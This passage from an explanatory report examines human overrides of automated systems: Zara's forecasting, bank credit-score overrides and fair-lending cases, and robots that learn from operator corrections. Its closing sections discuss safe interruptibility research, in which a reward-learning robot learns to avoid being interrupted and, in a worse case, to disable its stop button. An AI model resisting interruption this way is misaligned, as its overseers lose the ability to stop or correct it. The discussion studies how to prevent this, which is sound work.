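Zara then added feedback on managers' revenue and made it easier to interpret, while leaving the underlying calculations largely unchanged. Managers who had overridden the system most often now followed it much more. Some of that change might have happened anyway, because people with extreme results in one campaign tend to be less extreme in the next. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that adherence rose only slightly among managers for countries where Zara owned the stores, who had already taken one of the added measures into account. This suggests that the new information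 had an effect.

So low adherence can have causes other than distrust. The Tokyo workers objected to the workload, and Zara's managers were tracking a different metric. Letting them adjust a forecast would have solved neither problem.

### Whose trust an override affects

All these studies concern the trust of the person who can override, usually measured by whether that person uses the system. Overrides may also affect the trust of the people whose decisions can be overridden and the people those decisions are about. In the child-protection office in Allegheny County, whether or not screeners trust the risk score, they must be able to trust a process in which a supervisor can refuse their request to close a flagged call. The family needs some reason to believe that the decision about it was fair. An override could raise one group's trust and lower another's. For example, a supervisor who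 can reverse any decision may feel comfortable with the score, while the screeners conclude that their work makes no difference.

Unexplained overrides by superiors could plausibly damage the trust of staff and of the people affected, but this is still a hypothesis with little direct evidence. Without a reason, staff cannot learn what they should have done differently, and a family cannot tell whether the override corrected a mistake or was arbitrary. None of the experiments described here had a superior reverse decisions without explanation and then measured how either group responded.

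The closest evidence about staff comes from studies of related questions. In laboratory experiments by the economists Falk and Kosfeld in 2006, excessive control by an employer could signal mistrust, but limiting what workers may do is different from reversing a decision they have made. In the Peruvian trial, Ferreira and Cermeño León also gave some cases a suggested completion date, chosen at random. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, so analysts responded to a suggestion. The trial did not test how they would respond if managers kept changing the dates without explanation.

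Evidence about people subject to automated decisions is mixed. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that workers accepted pay cuts from an AI manager without losing motivation, which suggests people don't always need a human in charge to stay cooperative. It also cautions that many experiments only pretend to use AI, and that people may dislike the idea of AI more than the experience of it. But when Sele and Chugunova asked their participants whether a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75. Some people may find it reassuring that somebody can override the machine, whether or not that person explains each override.

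An override can also please the people it affects and still be a bad decision, as when managers cut the stock orders of independent car-parts dealers.

An organisation could test the hypothesis on its own staff. Superiors would explain a random half of their overrides to the employee who made or prepared the decision, and leave the other half unexplained, as they do now. The organisation could then compare how carefully the two groups prepare later cases, how often they raise problems and whether they stay. It should compare explained overrides with unexplained ones because a reversal may annoy anyone, whatever the reason for it. Running this test on the people affected by the decisions would be harder, because some of them have a legal right to an explanation.

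### When the power to adjust is worth its cost

Letting people adjust a forecast can increase its use while making it less accurate. Let H be the average error of people who forecast alone, M the error of the unchanged model and A the error of the model after people adjust it. Suppose a share a of staff use the model when they cannot adjust it, and a larger share b use it when they can. If everyone else forecasts alone, adjustment reduces the average error when

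b(H − A) > a(H − M)

In the second round of Dietvorst's third experiment, the average error was 24.5 points for people who relied on themselves, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 20.25 for those who adjusted its forecasts freely. With these figures, allowing free adjustment reduces the overall average error only if it increases the share of people who use the model by about half or more, for example from 40 to 60 per cent. People who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 points had an average error of 17.9, so with that limit any increase in use would reduce the overall error. These figures are only a rough guide because participants chose their own methods.

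The formula also shows when the argument from adoption fails. If a firm can require everyone to use the model, a and b are both 1, and adjustment helps only if A is smaller than M. Staff then need information the model lacks, such as the car-parts merchants had about new products. In the Zurich experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person, so H equalled M and greater use of the algorithm could not offset the loss from adjustment. Hotels may also lose more than they gain by letting managers adjust prices. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* estimates that leaving room prices entirely to the algorithm would increase revenue, even though the hotel would lose the managers' information.

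Letting staff adjust forecasts is most attractive when they are free to ignore the system, would do much worse without it and can make only small changes. The need for adjustments may also be temporary, since people who had adjusted the model's forecasts were later more willing to use them unchanged. A firm could allow adjustments when it introduces a system and measure each month whether they still help, although the evidence for this comes from a single session with online participants.

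A tight limit also prevents the overrides that help most. Someone who knew about Professor Glotz's broken leg, but could change the forecast by only ten points, would still have to put his chance of going to the cinema at 80 per cent. A firm that limits routine adjustments should therefore let staff exceed the limit when they can name a new fact.

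## Bank lending, where overrides are logged with reasons

The US agencies that supervise banks have long wanted lenders to ask for such facts. A loan officer may overrule a credit score, but the bank should record the reason and later check whether the borrower repaid.

A credit score adds up points for facts such as past payments, current debts and time in the same job. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) explains in *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of its manual for examining credit card lenders, that developers usually start with at least 1,000 borrowers who repaid, 1,000 who did not and about 750 applicants whom the lender refused. The developers look for the facts that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not, and assign points to each possible answer.

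The bank then chooses a cut-off, the score below which it refuses credit. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default. If p is the chance of default, the expected profit is 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p, which is positive only if p is below 10 per cent. So the bank should set its cut-off at the score where one borrower in ten defaults.

An officer makes a low-side override by lending to someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override by refusing someone above it. The economist Stanley Longhofer gives an example of each in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views on mortgage lending. An officer might lend to an applicant who missed payments during an illness but has since recovered, and might refuse one with an excellent score who has just lost a job. In both cases the score lacks context, as in the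 example of the professor's broken leg.

### What supervisors asked of lenders

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. It sorted overrides by reason: a bank policy for certain kinds of application, information that the score leaves out (such as large deposits at the bank), or a loan officer's gut feeling. It told banks to set a maximum override rate, decide who could override and when, and report loan performance separately for each reason. It also told them to phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective" as soon as possible.

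The OCC also told banks how to calculate the rates:

low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off

high-side rate = refusals above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

Some banks reported fewer overrides by sending everyone who scored within a certain range, such as 190 to 210, to an officer and leaving these cases out of the count. The OCC called this inappropriate and told them to use the top of the range as the cut-off when counting. In this example, approving someone who scored 205 would be a low-side override.

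The FDIC's reason for limiting overrides was that a bank that makes very many might as well have no cut-off and can no longer tell how well its score works. Guidance from the OCC (2011), developed with the Federal Reserve, focused more on what overrides reveal about the model. If officers override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

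The OCC withdrew both of its earlier documents on 17 April in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's predictions with what happened. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

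The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and some AI models, but not generative AI or AI agents, so each bank has to work out its own controls for those. Yet according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the OCC thinks banks may start using such systems more for "material financial decisions". In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, but in June The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this as a plan. A bank that lets an AI agent recommend loans therefore has less federal guidance on logging overrides than a bank with a simple points system had in 1997.

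### What a bank can learn from 60 overrides

Suppose a bank with the profits and losses above receives 1,000 applications, of which 700 score above the cut-off and 300 below. Its officers make 60 overrides and give each one a reason code, a short label from a fixed list. Two years later the log looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Reason code | Decision | Overrides | Defaults the score predicted | Actual defaults | Profit |
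|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified savings | Lend below the cut-off | 30 | 6 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Long-standing customer | Lend below the cut-off | 20 | 4 | 4 | −$20,000 |
| Insecure job | Refuse above the cut-off | 10 | 0.5 | Unknown | Unknown |

The bank can see from the reason codes that one group of loans made money and the other lost the same amount. Without the codes, it would see only five defaults in 50 loans and zero profit, which would give it no reason to keep or stop the low-side overrides.

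The borrowers with savings defaulted much less often than their scores predicted, which suggests that the score is missing a useful variable. If so, the bank should add savings to the score, and most of these overrides would become unnecessary.

The long-standing customers defaulted exactly as often as the score predicted, so the officers' loyalty to them added no information about risk. At a default rate of 20 per cent, the loans lose money. The bank should stop making these overrides unless it earns enough from these customers in other ways to cover the loss.

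These conclusions need some caution because the numbers are small. If savings made no difference, 30 loans with a 20 per cent risk of default would still produce one default or none about once in 100 times. If a bank had 30 useless codes, each applied to 30 such loans, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one looked this good. The evidence against the second code is weaker still. If these customers' true default rate were 10 per cent, the rate at which the loans break even, four or more of the 20 would default about 13 per cent of the time. The OCC's old rule helps here because it puts the burden of proof on the override, so the bank can stop making the loans without first proving that they lose money.

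Officers may also have chosen savers who had other strengths, such as a steady employer, and savings may have had little to do with the result. The bank can check this among applicants above the cut-off, since it lends to nearly all of them. If those with savings default less than others with the same score, savings probably matter.

According to the OCC, it can take 18 to 24 months to see whether a borrower is creditworthy, and the economy may change in the meantime. In one of the OCC's examples, a score that used to mean 60 good borrowers for every bad one comes to mean only 30. If default rates had doubled like this across the whole bank, the score would imply eight defaults among the long-standing customers rather than four. Their loans would still have lost money, but the officers would have been right that these borrowers were safer than their scores implied. The bank should therefore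 compare overridden loans with other loans from the same months, as well as with the original forecast.

An advantage of waiting is that the bank can check each officer's judgment against repayments before it changes the score, whereas a robot that learns directly from its operator's corrections can copy the operator's mistakes.

### Refusals that leave no result

The bank can't tell whether the ten applicants it refused for an insecure job would have repaid, because it made them no loans. Researchers could only estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, but a bank can observe some of its missing outcomes by lending to some of the people its officers want to refuse.

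*Model Management Best Practices*, by the credit-score company FICO, advises lenders with many high-side overrides (applicants rejected despite passing the score cutoff) to consider approving a small portion of them and seeing how those loans perform. The bank should choose that portion at random, because loan officers would probably pick the safest applicants.

Suppose a larger bank refuses 400 applicants a year because their jobs are insecure. The score puts their risk of default at 5 per cent, but the officers believe it is 20 per cent. To test this, the bank approves 100 of them at random. If the score is right, about five default and the bank earns $50,000, so refusing all 400 had been costing it $200,000 a year. If the officers are right, about 20 default and the test costs $100,000, but the bank learns that job security belongs in the score. The smaller bank could not run a useful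 test in one round. If it approved five of its ten refusals and the true risk was 20 per cent, there would be a one-in-three chance of no defaults.

The FDIC's manual argues that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, costs too much and may do harm. Developers instead make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, a method called reject inference. The cost argument is strong for applicants far below the cut-off, but weaker for those above it, whose scores already predict profitable loans. The harm argument still applies, because a default also hurts the borrower. The bank should leave applicants who clearly cannot repay, such as someone who has just lost their only income, out of such lending.

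### Discrimination through unexplained exceptions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, and it still applies now that the OCC has withdrawn its guidance. If lenders decide by score alone, two applicants with the same score get the same answer, though the score itself can still put some groups at a disadvantage. Once officers can override the score, they may make exceptions for some applicants and not for others who are equally qualified.

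The best-documented case concerns Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. According to the Justice Department's complaint in *United States of America v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank*, loan officers had broad discretion to override scores on home improvement loans. They applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly, and the bank did too little to monitor them. From 1995 to 1997 the bank refused 8.9 per cent of white applicants and 32.0 per cent of Black applicants.

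Those rates alone do not prove discrimination, since the two groups may have differed in income or debts, and the bank did not score about a third of the applications. An OCC analysis of the scored loans provides stronger evidence. It found that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be rejected as white applicants, after allowing for the other factors the bank used. The government alleged that officers rejected Black applicants above the cut-off more often than white applicants above it, and made exceptions less often for Black applicants below it.

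The bank denied the allegations and settled in 1999, so no court ruled on them. Under the settlement published by the Justice Department, it paid $3 million into a compensation fund, based on an estimate of $12,000 per refused application, or about 250 applications. The bank that had acquired it moved decisions from the branches to a central office, where senior staff reviewed every refusal. It also limited the percentage of overrides and let only a few senior managers make exceptions to policy.

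Recording a reason for every override would not by itself have revealed such a pattern. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants fall just below the cut-off, and all of them have verified savings. Officers approve 20 of the white applicants and five of the Black applicants. The log contains 25 entries, each with a true and sensible reason, but it omits the 175 people who qualified for the same exception and did not get it. The bank has to compare everyone near the cut-off to find the discrimination. The OCC's examiners were told to check in this way, by comparing approved exceptions with refused applicants from protected groups who had similar scores.

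Override logs don't record some favours. The OCC warned that staff might help one applicant improve an application before scoring but not help another. In the San Francisco Fed's collection, Dan Immergluck, a researcher on access to credit, adds that a lender could in effect leave discriminatory overrides to outside mortgage brokers and report hardly any of its own.

### Codes chosen for the auditor

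An officer who wants to approve a friend's loan can enter whichever code an auditor is least likely to question. A false reason can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose officers in the earlier example also enter "verified savings" for 30 applicants who have none, and six of them default. The code now covers seven defaults in 60 loans, or nearly 12 per cent, which is above the break-even rate. The bank would conclude that savings don't matter and stop accepting a good reason for lending.

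FICO advises lenders to remove vague codes such as "miscellaneous". Removing them makes the log easier to analyse but may push officers to choose a precise code that is false. It is safer to require evidence for each code, such as a bank statement for savings, and to check a sample of files. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, recommends such sampling in the San Francisco Fed's collection. A bank could also keep a code for gut feeling, which the OCC recognised as a separate category. Officers would then have less reason to invent a fact, and the bank could measure how good their hunches are.

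### Limits that block good overrides

A limit on the number of overrides restricts good and bad ones alike. BankersOnline, a trade website, told a reader that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10 per cent of scores, although no written procedure contained that figure. The bank in the example overrode 6 per cent of all scores, but its low-side rate was 50 out of 300, or about 17 per cent. A 10 per cent limit on the low-side rate would have allowed only 30 of those loans. If officers had cut overrides under both reason codes in proportion, they would have turned away 12 savers and eight long-standing customers, and the bank would have had less evidence that savings matter.

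A monthly limit can also make overrides arbitrary. If the officers have used up their allowance by the 28th, they can't make an exception for an applicant identical to one who got an exception on the 3rd.

Longhofer worries that lenders already override too little, because a careful second look takes effort and investors may not want to buy a loan that the score rejected. He cites research suggesting that lower-income and minority households more often have unusual circumstances that a score cannot handle. A strict limit on overrides could hurt some of the people whom fair-lending law protects, even though it reduces officers' opportunities to discriminate.

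The OCC wrote that no single override rate suits every lender, because a reasonable level depends on the product and on how the bank uses the score. It accepted a temporary rise while a bank switches to a new system. It also wanted banks to watch their override rates for signs that the model was missing an important factor. LaCour-Little likewise thinks a high rate may mean it is time to rebuild the score.

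A limit makes most sense while the bank is waiting for results. If the 50 low-side loans had defaulted at the predicted rate of 20 per cent, the bank would have lost $50,000 before it knew whether its officers' reasons were any good. It could start with a separate limit for each reason code, raise the limit for savings once those loans had performed well, and eventually add savings to the score.

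## Robots that learn from the operator's corrections

A bank may wait two years to learn whether its officers' overrides were right before it changes the score. Some robots learn from overrides within hours, because their developers feed the operator's corrections straight into training. A correction can then improve thousands of later movements, or make them worse if the operator was wrong.

These robots usually start by imitating people. An operator moves the robot's arms by remote control while the system records the camera images and the movements. Developers then use the recordings to train a policy, a program that turns what the robot observes into its next movement.

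### Why a robot that only imitates goes astray

Suppose a robot that learned from recordings of an operator picking up cups closes its gripper slightly too far to the left and knocks one over. The operator rarely knocked cups over, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next, and the robot is now more likely to make another, bigger mistake. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes these compounding errors in *π∗0.6* (2025), the announcement of a model of the same name. The company says demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but very rarely every time.

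*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can accumulate when a robot learns by imitating an expert. Suppose a task takes T steps and the robot's policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the robot would make Tε of them on average. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where the robot gets every remaining step wrong. The robot has T chances to make that first mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 100. The T²ε bound is a worst case, and a robot that can return to familiar situations will do much better.

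### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It gets the expert's advice on the situations that the robot actually reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
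4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also share control in the early rounds, because a poor first policy wastes time in situations that a better one would never reach.

With DAgger, the robot's extra cost compared with the expert is at most

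uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations the robot reached during training. The factor u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake within about five steps, u is about 5. With the same T and ε as before, the main term is 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, compared with 100 for plain imitation. But in tasks where a mistake can't be repaired, such as when the robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

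The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because its policy has to handle a wider range of situations and may therefore have a higher ε. This version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round, a number of rounds that grows with uT, and a strongly convex measure of error, a mathematical condition that large neural networks do not meet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns that the improved bound does not guarantee good performance from a limited amount of data. The theorem explains why corrections are worth collecting, but a developer cannot use it to calculate how many a real robot needs.

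### Taking over only when necessary

In DAgger, the expert has to give the right action without being in control of the robot, which people are bad at. A driver whose steering wheel does not control the car can't feel the effect of turning it, and may turn it too far. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, warn that this arrangement can make the robot less safe and the expert's answers worse.

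In human-gated DAgger, an expert watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into trouble and hands control back afterwards. The robot learns from what the expert does while in control. The method worked better than DAgger and plain imitation in a driving task, in simulation and with a real car.

*Physical AI* also describes ThriftyDAgger, which relies on escalation instead of the overrides used in human-gated DAgger. The robot asks for help when several versions of its policy disagree about the next action, or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The operator doesn't have to watch all the time, but the robot won't ask for help with mistakes it makes confidently, a weakness it shares with the breast-screening software. An operator who watches can catch those mistakes, but may miss them once bored.

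### How π∗0.6 learns from corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, announced in November 2025, is trained on both the robot's own practice and corrections from a human operator who decides when to take over. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movement commands, here 50 per second. The training method is called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025).

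The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the particular task. Next, the robot attempts the task hundreds of times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who watches and takes over to correct mistakes. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

A second model, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Recap uses its predictions to calculate the advantage of each action:

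advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, then 320 a second later, after the robot has taken 50 steps. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is 30. If the prediction had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30.

Recap labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the new attempts count as positive. They then train the main model on all the data, with the labels attached. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the label "positive", so the model produces the kind of movement that led to faster progress. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them.

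Recap labels everything the operator does during a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself. The robot has to improve its speed and finer movements through practice.

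### Faster work and fewer failures

Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions that had learned each task from demonstrations but had not yet practised it:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about half |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
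| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

The failure rate roughly halved for the varied laundry and the espresso. The final models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time or more on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In the box task, successes per hour fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second, so a factory that stopped after one round would have concluded that the method had failed.

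These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. In three of the four tasks, the robot learned from both corrections and its own attempts, and there was no comparison group that used only one of them. The T-shirt robot improved by half without any corrections. The developers left them out partly because the robot had become nearly as fast as the operators, so the operators found it hard to correct.

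In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and its success rate reached 97 per cent. The paper's main text describes the robot as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test. The result therefore doesn't show how much a robot can learn from practice alone.

### Results from 2026

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, attached a small network to one of Physical Intelligence's models and had the robot practise only the hardest few seconds of a task, with occasional help from an operator. The success rate for driving in a small screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. On some tasks, the hardest part took about a third as long as before.

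The researchers also trained the original model to plug in an Ethernet cable using only the operators' corrections. It succeeded about as often as the robot that had practised, but it gained much less speed, because a robot that copies people is limited by how fast they work. Half of the practised robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration by the expert operators. It had also learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, which none of the operators had shown it. The original model was already reliable at this task, so the comparison is better evidence about speed than about whether corrections can make an unreliable robot reliable.

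In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported that a single general model matched the success rates of the separate π∗0.6 models, sometimes at higher speed. Its training data included experience those models had collected, so one robot's corrections and practice can benefit a later model. People could also coach the model in words, as when a coach talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer one step at a time. The developers used several such sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot then did the task much better without a coach.

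Operators also correct robots in ordinary businesses. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes accounts by two companies that use the developer's earlier π0.6 model. Weave's robots fold laundry, and remote staff step in when necessary. When the developer added Weave's data to the model's general training, interventions fell by 50 per cent and repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and one worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses the data from these interventions to improve the next model.

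The drop in missed grasps is better evidence of progress than the drop in interventions, because operators can also intervene less when they pay less attention. Developers will need to watch for inattention in more places, since *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside companies could start training Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data.

### What a correction leaves out

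When an operator takes over, the robot's developers can infer that the robot's last action was bad and the operator's was better, but not why. An operator might pull the arm back from a red cup because the grip was crooked, the cup was too hot or a colleague was reaching for it. The recorded movement could be the same in all three cases, but the robot should respond differently to each next time. If the operator also entered a short reason, like the codes that loan officers enter, the developers could tell the cases apart.

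The operator may also react long after the real mistake. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at the wrong angle, the problem may not show until the robot tries to insert it. An operator who takes over at that point will show the robot how to recover from a bad grasp, but not how to avoid one. A good value function can help because its prediction should drop at the moment of the grasp.

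Actions the operator leaves alone are even harder to interpret. The operator may have approved of them, failed to notice a mistake, or decided a small mistake was not worth an interruption. A developer who counts every untouched action as good will repeat the error of treating a tired programmer's approvals as evidence that an agent is safe. Recap avoids this by labelling the robot's own actions according to their advantage, whether or not anybody intervened.

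### The cost of arbitrary corrections

The simplest way to see how arbitrary corrections harm learning is to treat each one as a yes-or-no label for whether the action was good. Suppose the operator knows the right answer but flips a share η of the labels at random. The robot sees many labels for the same kind of action and goes with the majority.

If the action is good and the operator never flips a label, 100 labels give "good" a lead of 100 votes over "bad". With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the expected lead is 70 − 30 = 40, and with 40 per cent it is only 20. In general, flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the expected lead by 1 − 2η. At these noise levels, chance typically moves the lead by nine or ten votes either way, so a lead of 20 is much less secure than a lead of 40.

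More labels help, but slowly. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of labels n, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the probability that the majority is wrong at no more than

e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2)

To keep this bound at the same level, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2η)²:

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
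|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

If each of the 360 corrected attempts in one round of the box task supplied a single yes-or-no label, and the operators got 40 per cent of them wrong, the labels would be about as useful as 14 correct ones. This is only a rough guide, since a real correction is a whole movement and contains more information than a single label.

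Randomly flipped labels are the mildest kind of arbitrary correction, because they eventually cancel out. A consistent bias is worse. If an operator stops the robot whenever it uses its left arm, because it looks clumsy, the labels will all agree, and more data will only strengthen the wrong lesson. The effect of an operator's mood falls between these two. If an operator is strict for a whole shift, as some bail judges were after hearing about a violent crime, a thousand labels from that shift contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

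A robot that copies movements can also learn faults that appear in only a minority of corrections. If one correction in five includes a pointless pause, a model trained to reproduce the operators' range of behaviour may pause one time in five. *ROVE* (2026) describes this problem in humanoid robots. Operators have to control a whole body and two hands remotely, so their corrections are often hesitant or wrong, and robots that treat them as expert behaviour can pick up the same faults. Yet *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts Recap to humanoid robots in shops, counts every correction as good.

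*ROVE* instead trains a value function on data of mixed quality and uses it to learn a better policy than the operators' corrections alone would teach. *BEE* (2026) measures how consistent the corrections are in each part of a movement. If operators always lower the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways by varying amounts, the robot stays close to the height they chose and has more freedom to find the best sideways position through practice. Relying on consistency should reduce the damage from random corrections, but the robot would closely follow a bad habit that all the operators share.

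Developers can estimate η without knowing the right answers by showing two operators the same recordings and asking each, separately, whether the robot's action was good. If both flip labels independently at rate η, they will disagree in a share 2η(1 − η) of cases, which is 18 per cent when η is 10 per cent and 42 per cent when η is 30 per cent. At 42 per cent disagreement, each label is worth about a sixth as much as a clean one. This test misses any mistakes that both operators make.

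### Learning to avoid the overseer

Unlike a robot that only imitates its operator, a robot that learns from rewards might gain by avoiding corrections, because an interruption can make it miss a reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. The owner set a higher reward for fetching because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, somebody has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward.

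If we ignore the time spent going outside, a trip now earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even on dry days when the owner wants it to fetch boxes. The person who carried it inside was protecting it from the rain and had no objection to fetching. In a worse case, a robot could learn to disable its stop button, since that would also prevent the loss of reward.

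Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They first propose that the system record a shutdown as a different action, which the operator temporarily forced on the robot. If the system instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and got no reward, carrying boxes will look like a bad choice. Whether the robot is safely interruptible then depends on how it learns from the record.

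### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning from rewards. Both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each action, they move its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in how they calculate that last part:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it.
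- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside. Carrying a box is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0, and nothing after that matters. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best available action, even when the operator forces a shutdown. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, which is a box half the time and a shutdown half the time, so it values going outside at 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

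Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change fixes Sarsa. When the operator interrupts, the modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its table with an action the robot's own policy might have chosen, not the one the operator forced on it.

The proofs apply only if the reward already describes the task correctly and the number of situations is finite. The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out accidents that it can't undo. It must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run.

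If the operator always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it could not explore outside and would never find out what it could earn there. In the proofs, pressing the button therefore stops the robot only with a probability that starts below 1 and gradually approaches it. One formula they allow is 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. With c = 0.01, it would ignore about 0.07 per cent, but it would also explore interrupted situations more slowly. Neither figure is acceptable for an emergency stop on a robot that works near people.

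Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but the extension shows that great learning ability does not by itself make a system resist interruption. They leave open whether developers can easily make every learning method safely interruptible, including those that adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. A later paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), studies several agents that learn at the same time.

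The distinction between the two methods is still useful for today's robots, although the proofs don't cover their neural networks. Recap's value function resembles Sarsa in that it learns from what actually happened, including any help from the operator. If operators correct every bad grasp of a portafilter and the coffee gets made, bad grasps will be followed by success in the training data. The value function may then rate bad grasps too highly, and the robot may come to depend on the operator's help. The π∗0.6 robots still improved, so this effect can't have outweighed the benefits of training. Xu and colleagues' method is closer to Safe Sarsa because it estimates what comes next from the robot's own policy, even after an operator has stepped in.

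### Which interruptions a robot should learn from

A robot trained with DAgger learns from the operator's actions, while a safely interruptible robot should learn the task as if the interruption had never happened. Either approach can be right, depending on why the operator intervened. A robot should learn from an operator who straightens a crooked grip, but not from one who stops it because of rain or a fire drill. If developers confuse the two cases, the robot will either repeat its mistakes or avoid useful work.

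The operator usually knows why they interrupted the robot, so the simplest remedy is to have them record the reason at the time. Two buttons would be enough, one for "the robot did something wrong" and one for "I stopped it for another reason". The developers could then train on the corrections and keep the other interruptions out of the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth. They should not delete the interrupted attempts, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can also introduce a bias. In the warehouse, for example, deleting them would remove most of the robot's experience of rain.

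Orseau and Armstrong think that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution. If a robot shuts down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, it should not resist, but it should also not be carrying a tray of glasses when the shutdown comes. A robot that learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put the tray down first.

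## Prescription renewals in Utah, where physician review is withdrawn in stages

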